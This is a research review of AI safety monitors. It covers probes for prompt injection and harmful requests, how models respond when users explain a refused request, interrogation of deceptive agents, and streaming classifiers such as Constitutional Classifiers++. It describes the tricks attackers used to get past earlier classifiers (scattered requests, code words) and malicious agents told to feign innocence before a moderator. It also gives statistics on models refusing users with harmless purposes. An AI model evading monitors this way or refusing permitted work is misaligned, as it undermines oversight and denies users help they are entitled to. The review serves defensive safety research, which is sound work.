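The position at which a reading is taken can also reveal the correct label. One example comes from research on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) replayed 80 recorded web tasks through a vision-language model, adding a banner with a malicious instruction to one screenshot in each task. A probe distinguished steps with the banner from clean steps, with an AUROC of 0.998.

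They then put other content in the same banner, at the same step and in the same place on the screen, and scored it with the same probe:

| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC, malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

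The probe detected a banner with text in it but couldn't distinguish a malicious instruction from gibberish. The 0.718 may reflect some sensitivity to meaning, but it is based on only five harmless instructions. The test set had only 20 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the comparison with gibberish is wide, from 0.33 to 0.65.

When the attacker's instructions were in text instead of a banner, the probe scored only 0.705 and 0.771 on two kinds of injection. A classifier given only four numbers about the step's position and length scored 1.000 on both. One of those numbers was the amount of text added relative to the clean version of the same step, which is always zero for a clean step, so the design guaranteed the perfect score. Comparing attacked and clean steps therefore couldn't test whether the probe responded to the injection's meaning.

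Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found the same problem in six models that act as text-based agents. Position and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without using the model. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean conversations at the point where the injection would have been, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an injection.

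Adding such cases to the training data as harmless examples lowered those figures to 17% and 11%. It also raised the AUROC for distinguishing attacks from their clean counterparts from 0.87 to 0.98. But in applications that weren't part of the training, the new probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

Multi-turn jailbreaks carry a similar risk, since the openly harmful message usually comes late. A probe trained to separate early turns from late ones could appear to recognise an attack.

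### Unseen data sources

Testing on data from a new source exposes shortcuts that the training and test sets share. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. On kinds of prompt left out of training, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a collection by other authors, their AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier.

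The probes still reacted partly to the appearance of harm. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Thresholds also didn't transfer between datasets, since one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a larger advantage in *Latent Safety Probes*, where probes reached an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886 on labels from an outside source, compared with 0.607 for word counts. They propose eleven tests for safety probes, and their data shows why several are necessary. In one scenario, the length of Llama's reply alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.995. In another, the prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, so the researchers had to fix the numbering and repeat the analysis.

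A stricter method holds out each data source in turn. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) did this with 13 benchmarks and found that adding a short instruction to classify the message before taking the reading raised the average AUROC by 3.8 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the gain doesn't depend on mentioning harm. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe measures harmfulness.

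### Interventions that change behaviour

Researchers can use interventions to test whether the property a probe detects affects what the model does, as Zhao and colleagues did by steering models along the harmfulness direction. But a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the direction represents harmfulness.

Shah and colleagues trained probes for 55 kinds of harm on Llama-3.1-8B, with ten harmful prompts for each. Average accuracy fell from 90% on held-out data to 65% on new datasets. Some of the highest-scoring words had no obvious link to the harm, such as "the" for one weapons probe and "Halifax" and "say" for employment scams. Even so, steering along the main direction shared by the probes lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%.

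Methods for measuring causal effects can also disagree. Li, Yang and colleagues compared three methods in four model families, and the methods ranked effect sizes differently in every family. A convincing intervention should therefore have a larger effect than random directions of the same size, and it should change the behaviour that its supposed meaning predicts. The reply inversion test meets the second requirement unusually well because recognising harm and refusing require opposite answers.

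### Controls in the timing studies

The main findings on timing used some of these controls, but none used all of them:

| Finding | Controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm appears at the last word and refusal at the markers after it (Zhao and colleagues) | Cases where harm and refusal come apart; steering | In a retest on misleading wording, word counts beat the resulting detector |
| A wrapped request scores high partway through and low at the end (Doda) | The same requests with and without a wrapper | No harmless requests in wrappers |
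| A harmful reply looks less harmful after more history (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Identical reply text | No benign conversations |
| Attacks become easier to separate over several turns (Husieva and Alvarez) | Versions with the history removed or replaced | Test conversations not matched by topic |
| Movement between turns can reveal an attack early (Kulkarni) | Word-count baseline; real conversations | No benign conversations with the same changes of topic |
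| The first sentence of reasoning can fix the outcome (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | Repeated sampling of replies | Only prompts with unstable outcomes |

The sceptics' objection mostly doesn't apply to the last finding, which comes from counting what the model does, without a probe. Doda's finding is among the most vulnerable to it, because the probes had learned only how plain harmful requests differ from benign ones. Within the part of the hidden state that the probes respond to, the difference between caught and missed jailbreaks pointed in much the same direction as the difference between plain harmful and benign prompts (cosine 0.68 to 0.78).

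A text-only classifier could show whether the timing in the other probe results reflects only when the revealing words appeared, as it could for the growing separation in multi-turn attacks.

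## Does the model change its judgment when the user explains?

Most models give much more useful answers once a user with a harmless purpose explains it, so a first refusal isn't final. But this doesn't show that the models can tell an honest explanation from an invented one. Follow-up questions can produce better evidence of intent than an explanation alone, although the main test so far used AI agents instead of people.

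### Clarification after a refusal

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulate users whose first message sounds more harmful than its purpose. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that it is for a marketing course. They use 398 such opening requests, each paired with a harmless purpose based on human annotations.

Each later message from the user makes one of seven scripted moves, which Gemini 3 Flash puts into natural language. The last column shows how far the usefulness of the next reply differs from the model's average, in percentage points:

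| Move | What the user does | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Explains the purpose without asking again | +16.4 |
| Benign re-asking | Asks again with the purpose in the question | +14.9 |
| Change of angle | Asks about a related topic that serves the purpose | +8.6 |
| Pushback or rephrasing | Objects to the refusal, or repeats the request in other words | −7.1 |
| Delaying | "Hmm, let me think" | −14.9 |
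| Acknowledgement | "I see, okay" | −16.1 |

To measure usefulness, Zheng and colleagues wrote a checklist for each request, listing an average of 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose. A conversation's score is the share of items that appear in at least one of the model's replies. Each request has 15 conversations of 4 to 12 turns. Ten include at least one of the first three moves, and five include none. The researchers also tried stating the purpose in the same message as the request.

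Here are the results for eight of the 14 models. The last two columns show the share of conversations in which a judge rated at least one reply as harmful. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Useful, first reply | Useful, purpose upfront | Useful, no explanation | Useful, with explanation | Harmful, first reply | Harmful, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 15.3 | 52.5 | 5.6 | 28.9 |
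| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.2 | 35.7 | 17.8 | 37.0 | 13.9 | 31.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 28.5 | 49.9 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 52.1 | 31.4 | 57.4 | 18.1 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6 | 67.6 | 44.1 | 66.3 | 24.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 49.6 | 75.2 | 9.4 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 42.8 | 65.4 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6 | 72.1 | 48.6 | 74.8 | 7.8 | 27.0 |

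Every model changed its response once the user explained, including DeepSeek-V3.1, which Zheng and colleagues call "locked in" because it is the only model that ended below its upfront score. It fell short by just 1.3 points, and its usefulness more than doubled after the first reply. Llama 4 Maverick is a better example of a model that withholds information, since it supplied only 37% of the information even after the user explained.

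Zheng and colleagues conclude that explaining over several turns works better than stating the purpose at the start. But the comparison is unfair, because the longer conversations have four replies on average in which to cover the checklist, and the upfront version has one. Equally long conversations without an explanation are a fairer control. Across the 14 models, explanations add 17 to 37 points to that baseline.

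The first reply still has some influence. In a regression across all models, a conversation that started 20 points lower than another ended about 12 points lower, other things being equal. Each message that revealed the purpose added about 10 points, so one extra explanation nearly made up the difference.

The negative figures for the other moves may arise because "I see, okay" doesn't ask for anything, so the reply needs little new information. This explanation is simpler than the one Zheng and colleagues suggest, which is that models treat a user who pauses to think as more suspicious than one who pushes back.

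#### The cost in harmful replies

Models also gave harmful replies more often when the user explained, but the increase varied widely between models. The share of conversations with a harmful reply rose by 4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 56 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

Part of the rise comes from having more replies. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, Qwen3-Next-80B's average rose from 1.5 on the first reply to 3.3 in conversations without an explanation and 3.9 in those with one, so three quarters of the increase occurred without an explanation. The judge's instructions have no separate field for the user's real purpose, so the judge may have marked some replies as harmful that were appropriate for that user.

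Justification reduced safety by 0.32 points on the same scale, less than the 0.84-point reduction from asking again with the purpose included. Refusing outright at the start gave no lasting protection, since conversations with explanations ended at an average of 3.0 to 3.3 however cautious the first reply was.

#### A change of judgment or a change of answer?

A model could give a more useful answer and still regard the original request as suspicious. When Zheng and colleagues built the checklists, they used GPT-4o to remove items that could help someone cause harm. Most of the remaining items, such as advice on checking sources, would be safe to give to anyone, so a model could supply them without trusting the user.

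A user's explanation also helps the model work out what to write about. When a user mentions a marketing course, for example, it becomes clear that an analysis of a celebrity's tone would help, which wasn't clear from the first message. To separate this effect from a change in perceived harm, researchers would have to measure the harmfulness signal in the model's hidden states before and after the explanation, but Zheng and colleagues didn't examine hidden states.

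### What a stated purpose is worth

Every simulated user in this test is honest, so a model could believe every explanation without becoming less useful. A real service also has users who lie, and a marketing course is easy to invent. Zheng and colleagues recognise this problem. They use human annotations to ensure that the simulated purposes are harmless, but this doesn't test how models respond when a malicious user makes the same claims.

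How much a claim should change the model's estimate depends on who makes it:

P(malicious | claim) = P(claim | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(claim)

Suppose 1,000 people send the same suspicious request, and 50 of them (5%) are malicious. After a refusal, 60% of the honest users say they need the information for a course, and so do 60% of the malicious ones. That makes 570 honest claims and 30 false ones. The chance that someone who makes the claim is malicious is 30/600, which is still 5%, so the claim carries no information about intent when both groups make it equally often.

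The result changes if malicious users make the claim at a different rate:

| Malicious users who make the claim | Honest claims | False claims | Chance that a claimant is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 570 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 60% | 570 | 30 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 570 | 45 | 7.3% |

In the last row, the explanation makes the user look more suspicious. The first row may describe a service where few attackers explain themselves, but that situation is unlikely to last. If explanations reliably lead to better answers, attackers will learn to give them, and explanations will lose their value as evidence.

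A user's explanation can be useful even if it has no value as evidence, as long as it narrows the request. For example, a model can help anyone analyze a celebrity's tone while still withholding instructions for impersonation. The model has to decide whether to believe the user only when the harmless purpose requires the same dangerous information as the harmful one.

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), an early study, suggests that models don't simply accept what users say about themselves. The researchers gave Llama 2 13B disguised harmful requests, preceded by about 100 statements about the user's character. Of the four favourable characters tested (curious, altruistic, law-abiding and uninterested in power), only the curious one significantly increased the share of requests the model answered. Most of the unfavourable ones reduced it. The researchers suggest that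 the model was more sceptical of self-praise than of self-criticism.

That interpretation is uncertain, because the statements also made the model refuse harmless requests more often, perhaps because a hundred sentences of self-description look odd. Directly altering the model's internal representation of the user raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 39% to as much as 52%. The model's impression of the user therefore affected its refusals, even though users had trouble changing that impression by describing themselves. Llama 2 is several generations old, so this is mainly of historical interest.

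### Asking questions instead of accepting claims

A system can get more information by asking questions that honest and dishonest users would answer differently. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated accounts modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some agents have hidden instructions to promote a product, push a political agenda, extract information or post spam, while others take part honestly.

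The moderator, a language model called Qwen3-8B, works as follows:

1. It reads the agent's post and gives each of the five possible intents a starting probability.
2. It asks up to three questions. One is an unexpected question about how the agent came to write the post, one asks for details that someone could check, and one confidently accuses the agent of having an outside goal and invites a correction.
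3. For each intent, it calculates how probable the agent's exact answer would be if the agent had that goal.
4. It updates the probabilities and stops early if it is at least 98% sure that the agent is malicious or benign.

The update for intent t is:

new P(t) ∝ old P(t) × exp(15.4 × [L(t) − typical L(t)])

L(t) is the average log-probability per token of the answer under that intent. Subtracting the typical value corrects for goals that make almost any answer look likely. Suppose spam and honest participation start out equally probable, and an answer's L(t) is 0.05 above the typical value for spam and 0.02 below the typical value for honest participation. The difference of 0.07 multiplies the odds of spam by exp(15.4 × 0.07), or about 2.9. If those were the only two possibilities, the probability of spam would rise from 50% to 75%.

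The questions raised the F1 score for separating malicious and benign agents from 0.66 to 0.75 in the communities used to tune the system. In new communities, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.70. The request for checkable details contributed almost nothing, perhaps because the moderator never checked them.

Al-Lawati and colleagues then told the malicious agents to act benignly if a moderator questioned them. They compared the system with a judge model that reads the same post and answers and decides directly. This is the share of malicious agents that each method caught, in percent:

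| Method | Communities | Normal | Told to act benignly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answers | Familiar | 67.2 | 70.6 |
| Judge | Familiar | 63.9 | 52.6 |
| Probability of the answers | New | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| Judge | New | 69.9 | 57.0 |

The judge accepted the agents' claims of innocence, and its recall fell by 11 to 13 points. The other method caught slightly more agents than before. Al-Lawati and colleagues explain that an agent that suddenly insists on its innocence sounds less like an ordinary participant. This resembles the last row of the earlier example, where malicious users make the claim more often than honest ones.

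The judge was better at catching agents in new communities when they weren't told to act benignly, but it also flagged 15.4% of benign agents there, compared with 7.0%. The evasion test was also simple, because the agents were given a general instruction to behave well and didn't know how the moderator scores answers.

It is unclear whether the method would work on people. The agents were small language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the moderator may have predicted their answers well because it is a similar model. A person's spelling, dialect or mood could change the probability of an answer without revealing anything about intent, and a practised liar could prepare for the questions.

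A chat assistant could also ask questions itself, but instructing it to do so doesn't make it better at recognising harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models different standing instructions and measured how well their refusals separated harmful from harmless requests, and how readily they refused requests of either kind. A model that goes from refusing 84% of harmful and 16% of harmless requests to refusing 93% and 31% refuses more readily, but separates the two about as well as before.

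The instructions mostly changed how readily the models refused. Models told to ask when the intent was unclear scored 2.28 on d′, the standard measure of separation, slightly below the 2.46 for models told to answer directly where possible. But the test ends after the model's first reply, so the user never answers the question and the test can't measure any benefit of asking. Gupta and Tanwisuth also point out that many safety tests count a clarifying question as a refusal, which makes a model that asks look overcautious.

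### When the goal changes in harmless tasks

Models often lose track of what users want, even when users are honest. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split ordinary programming, database, tool-use and maths tasks into pieces and gave the model one piece per message. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 92.7% to 48.5%.

They argue that the model can still do the task but misreads what the user wants. If it always failed after a misreading and otherwise did as well as usual, its score would imply that it understood the request 52% of the time (48.5/92.7). As evidence, they had another model rewrite the whole conversation as one clear request, using rules learned from earlier failures. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%, recovering a little over half of the loss.

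Misreading is only part of the explanation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests conversations in which users add details, revise them or switch to a related task. GPT-5.5's accuracy on maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5% after six such changes. Switching tasks lowered accuracy the most, to 87.5% after two switches, compared with 97.0% after two revisions.

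Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current goal after each turn. It was right 96% to 99% of the time when the user had added or revised details, but only 82% when the user had switched goals twice. In database tasks with two switches, giving GPT-5.5 the correct goal at every turn raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%. It reached 80% when the whole task came in one message, so the rest of the conversation still made it harder to act on the correct goal.

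A remark sometimes still influences the model after the user withdraws it. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had users propose a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then reject it. Average accuracy across eight models was 55.4% without the proposal and 47.4% with it, although the correct answer was the same. The new errors often contained the rejected detail. Two clarifying questions that changed nothing also lowered accuracy, to 51.0%.

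These results make two safety failures plausible. A model might keep treating a request as harmful after the user has cleared up a misunderstanding, or it might rely on a harmless purpose from early in the conversation after the requests have moved on to something else. The studies don't show either failure directly, because they measure correct answers to harmless tasks, not refusals. The clarification results suggest the first failure is usually partial, since every model became more useful after an explanation.

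The larger difference is that the users in these tasks always mean what they say, so the model should adopt each accepted change. In a safety decision, the model sometimes has good reason to doubt a change. Chen and colleagues trained four models to follow the user's latest decision, which raised their average accuracy by 10.8 points. Nobody has tested whether such training also makes a model easier to mislead with a false explanation.

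## How do streaming monitors decide that enough evidence has arrived?

A streaming monitor scores a reply token by token as the model writes it, and usually acts as soon as the score crosses a threshold. Developers reduce false alarms from single words by averaging the score over neighbouring tokens, training the monitor to accept harmless openings, or sending suspicious cases to a second classifier. Averaging also delays detection, and neither of the two main papers on these methods measures the delay.

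### One label for many prefixes

A streaming monitor has to score every prefix of an exchange, meaning the prompt and the reply so far. But training data usually has only one label for the whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges start with harmless text.

Suppose ten exchanges share the same opening paragraph about the history of chemistry, and five of them go on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful five times and harmless five times, so the monitor learns to score it at 50%. This score is a reasonable forecast of how the exchange will end, but a monitor that stops replies has to detect whether harm has already appeared.

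Training a monitor on labels that mark where the harm begins seems to affect how soon it flags unsafe replies more than how many it catches. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes a monitor called ToRA, trained on such labels, that caught 83.6% of unsafe replies at a 5% false-positive rate, with a median delay of 5 tokens. A version trained without them caught 85.0%, with a median delay of 25 tokens. This was a pilot with one training run, but the difference in delay is large, and detection rates alone would not have shown it.

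### Judging the reply together with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented monitor trained on labels for whole exchanges, an Anthropic system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version had one classifier for the prompt and another that saw only the reply. Attackers got past it by scattering pieces of a request through a longer text, or by having the model answer in harmless-sounding code words that make sense only when read with the prompt.

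The new system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the reply in small batches of tokens, with the prompt always in its context. A reply about "food flavourings" looks innocent without the prompt, which uses the phrase to mean something else.

A monitor that takes the prompt as input can also give it too much weight. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that in an intermediate version of its monitor, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the reply. At the first token, the score was 0.59 for harmless replies that the monitor went on to flag and 0.24 for those it didn't. The reply had barely begun, so the difference must have come from the prompt.

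### The cascade

The exchange classifier takes 50% more compute to run than the previous system. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two classifiers in a cascade. The first stage uses little compute and checks every exchange, then passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

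In the first version of the cascade, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first stage was a separate language model that processed every exchange, and it accounted for about 77% of the computation. The final version replaces it with a linear probe on the hidden states of the model that writes the reply. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

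For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores can be any number, and positive values suggest harm. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−4) = −0.15, so with a threshold of 0 the reply continues. The combination works better than either part alone, probably because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their rankings of jailbreak attempts agree less than the rankings from two separate classifiers do.

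The probe sends about 5.5% of requests to the second stage, and the system refuses 0.05% of all requests.

The second stage can't catch anything the first stage misses. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, shows this in a similar cascade, where adding a second stage raised the average score on a jailbreak test from 95.16 to 96.72. All the gain came from removing false alarms. On ordinary instructions, the first stage flagged 0.215% of replies, and the second reduced this to 0.056%.

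### How the probe learns to wait

The probe in the Anthropic system scores each token using the hidden states from every layer. Two changes to its training make it less likely to react too early.

The first is a sliding mean, which replaces each token's score with the average over the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, so the isolated spike no longer crosses a threshold of 0.

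The second change is a weighted loss, the loss being the measure of error that training reduces. Write z(t) for the averaged score at token t and error(t) for the usual penalty when that score disagrees with the exchange's label. Then:

loss = sum over t of w(t) × error(t)

w(t) = exp(z(t)) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Tokens with high scores get nearly all the weight. Suppose the averaged scores at three points in an exchange are −3, −3 and 3. The weights are about 0.25%, 0.25% and 99.5%, which gives these losses:

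| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the weights above |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe is right to score the harmless opening low and the later text high. Equal weights still penalise it heavily for the low early scores, while the weighted loss hardly penalises it at all. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weighted loss penalises it about three times as much as equal weights do. The weighted loss therefore suits a monitor that blocks the rest of a reply after a single flag.

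The weights depend on the probe's own scores, which are close to random at the start of training. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, points out that a token that scores high by chance could then dominate the loss. Its method keeps the weights nearly equal until the scores start to differ.

SingProbe's comparison is also a useful outside test of Anthropic's loss, because every version used the same training data and base model. The AUROC for telling harmful tokens from harmless ones was 0.923 with equal weights, 0.948 with Anthropic's loss and 0.948 with SingProbe's correction. The weighted loss clearly helped, and the problem with early training made almost no difference.

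Even so, a score can still be partly a forecast of the rest of the reply. SingProbe took 500 prompts, each with a harmless opening of a reply, recorded the score at the end of each opening, and had the model continue each one eight times. About 2% of the continuations turned unsafe in the lowest-scoring group, compared with 43% in the highest-scoring group. The hidden states may contain information about where the reply is heading. But the probe can also pick up information about the prompt, so the high scores may simply come from the more harmful prompts.

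When the Anthropic probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the sliding mean:

new average = γ × current score + (1 − γ) × old average

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average responds. This version stores only one number between tokens, whereas a sliding mean keeps the last 16 scores.

### Refusals, cost and attacks

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The attack counts come from people Anthropic paid to find ways around the safeguards. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions and each of those answers is at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

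| System | Relative computing cost | Share of traffic refused | High-risk attacks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system's refusal rate is 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% Cunningham and colleagues measured when they ran their own version of the first system. That is a fairer comparison than the headline one, which uses the 0.38% reported in Anthropic's 2025 paper on the first system. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. These rates come from different periods and different Claude models, so small differences may mean little.

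Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which can include harmful ones. Refused harmless queries therefore make up at most 0.05% of all queries.

The often-quoted 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the original design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0, while the 2025 system added 23.7%.

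The attack results are encouraging but rest on small numbers. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. But if the first and final systems were equally easy to break, and every attempt were independent, a result this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence for judging the prompt and reply together is stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time.

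Real attempts aren't independent, because people build on what worked before. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Experts outside the paid programme found attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked across all the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

On about 7,000 stored jailbreak exchanges, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers, which suggests it still relied partly on technical vocabulary.

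### When one technical term is enough

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Constitutional Classifiers++*, examines this problem. In one example, a novelist asks for names for a fictional disease and suggests "Neo-Ebola", and a probe trained with Anthropic's loss flags the request.

He et al. blame how training combines scores. Suppose an exchange has four separate windows with average scores of 6, −2, −2 and −2, so the maximum is 6 and the mean is 0. A second exchange with four windows at 2 has a maximum and mean of 2, so it ranks as less suspicious than the first by maximum but more suspicious by mean. Anthropic's loss puts 99.9% of its weight on the window that scores 6 in the first exchange, so in training it behaves almost like the maximum.

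A mean over the whole exchange would have the opposite problem, because a long harmless conversation could hide a short harmful passage. He and colleagues compromise by averaging only the K highest window scores:

exchange score = (1/K) × sum of the K highest values of z(t)

With K = 2, the spiky exchange scores (6 − 2)/2 = 2, the same as the steady one. With K = 4, the spiky exchange scores 0. The experiments used K = 8, which worked better than 4 or 16.

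They also add a penalty for uneven scores:

penalty = sum of p(t) × [z(t) − μ]² / sum of p(t)

Here p(t) is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the window's score, and μ is the average score under those weights. The penalty is about 15.9 for the scores 6, −2, −2 and −2, and zero for four equal scores. Training multiplies the penalty by 0.01 and applies it only to harmless exchanges, where an isolated spike is a mistake. Harmful exchanges are exempt because they can have real evidence in separate places, such as an early request and a much later follow-up.

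The formulas don't quite guarantee the agreement between several parts of the text that He and colleagues want. Their windows are 16 tokens long and move forward one token at a time, so one extreme token affects 16 windows in a row. If a single token scores 30 and all the others score −2, each of those 16 windows averages 0. The eight highest windows can therefore all owe their scores to the same token. The penalty also doesn't depend on the order of the windows, so it doesn't distinguish a continuous passage from scattered spikes.

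The method improves detection, whatever the reason. He and colleagues report that the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by "35.55%" compared with strong streaming probes. If a probe caught 40%, the method would catch about 54% if the figure is a relative gain, or about 76% if it is in percentage points.

The figure is almost certainly in percentage points. The paper also reports a "16.80%" gain on a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates, and on Llama-3.1-8B that measure rose from 65.35 to 82.15, which is exactly 16.80 points. Averaging the top windows accounts for 13.5 of those points, and the penalty accounts for the rest.

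The gains depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Gain over Anthropic's loss, low-false-positive AUROC |
|---|---|
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 points |
| Chemistry, three models | 1.7 to 2.8 points |
| General high-stakes conversations, three models | 0.3 to 1.1 points |

The general conversations average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in the biology and chemistry sets. On Llama, a fine-tuned classifier scored 74.0 on the general conversations and the new probe scored 66.5. He and colleagues suggest that evidence has less time to accumulate in short conversations, and that the labels follow looser definitions. But the labels in these general datasets mark whether a situation is high-stakes, and some of the datasets consist of medical notes or conversations about mental health. The weaker results may therefore be due to the change of task as much as to the length.

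The most direct test of the keyword problem uses 448 harmless prompts that mention dangerous biological terms in contexts like crossword clues and translations. The new method raised the ordinary AUROC by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3-8B, but another probe did better on both models. The fine-tuned classifier also did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests, so the problem isn't limited to probes. In other examples, the new probe still flagged players who wanted advice on a video game about spreading a disease. Long professional conversations full of technical terms also remain difficult for it.

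### More evidence takes longer to arrive

Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms because an isolated word no longer triggers the monitor. It also delays detection, since the monitor has to process more of a harmful passage before flagging it.

A moving average that responds slowly is less affected by stray tokens but takes longer to detect real harm. Suppose harmless tokens score −3, harmful ones score 3, the threshold is 0, and γ is the weight given to each new token. With γ = 0.5, one stray harmful token raises the average from −3 to the threshold, and a second in a row pushes it over. With γ = 0.1, one stray token raises the average only to −2.4, but it takes seven harmful tokens in a row to cross the threshold. He et al. tested four values of γ from 0.1 to 0.7, and detection was best at 0.1, the slowest setting.

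Averaging the top eight windows has a less direct effect because it happens only in training. It trains the probe to give isolated terms less weight, so the probe's score may take longer to build up. In use, the monitor doesn't wait for eight suspicious windows.

Neither paper measures the delay. Cunningham et al. count an attack as stopped if the system flags it at any point in the reply, even on the last token, and note that this may understate the attackers' success. He et al. also evaluate whole exchanges.

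*Run One, Get Two* does measure it, on 813 unsafe replies. The table shows the median number of tokens between the start of the harm and the alarm:

| Monitor | Caught at 5% false positives | Delay at 5% false positives | Delay at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 | 8.3 |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 | 17 |

Lowering the false-positive rate lengthens the delay for every monitor. The increase is largest for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which raises an alarm only after two unsafe tokens in a row, though the monitors differ in other ways that could also explain this. The longest delay is only about a dozen words, and whether that matters depends on what those words contain.

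Some monitors wait for larger units of text. *SentGuard* (2026) judges one sentence at a time and catches 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two sentences, but it also flags 7.41% of safe ones.

Early detection in a benchmark can be misleading. *PGuard* flagged 86.3% of the unsafe replies it caught within the first 10% of their tokens. But *SingProbe* reports that most unsafe replies in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, so a monitor can look fast just by reacting to the prompt. The benchmark in *SingProbe* adds replies with long harmless openings and safe refusals of harmful requests.

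A monitor can also stop a reply too soon. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first explicitly unsafe token in 300 replies. Two monitors trained on token-level labels, including a version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, tended to stop replies before that point, as they would if they were reacting to keywords.

Measured delay also depends on where the harm is taken to begin. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) notes that an unsafe sentence usually opens with neutral words, so the start of the sentence is too early to mark as the start of the harm. The paper counts an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the passage marked as unsafe. A monitor that fires on the first word of every reply would therefore always count as on time.

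## Should a safety decision wait until the judgment has settled?

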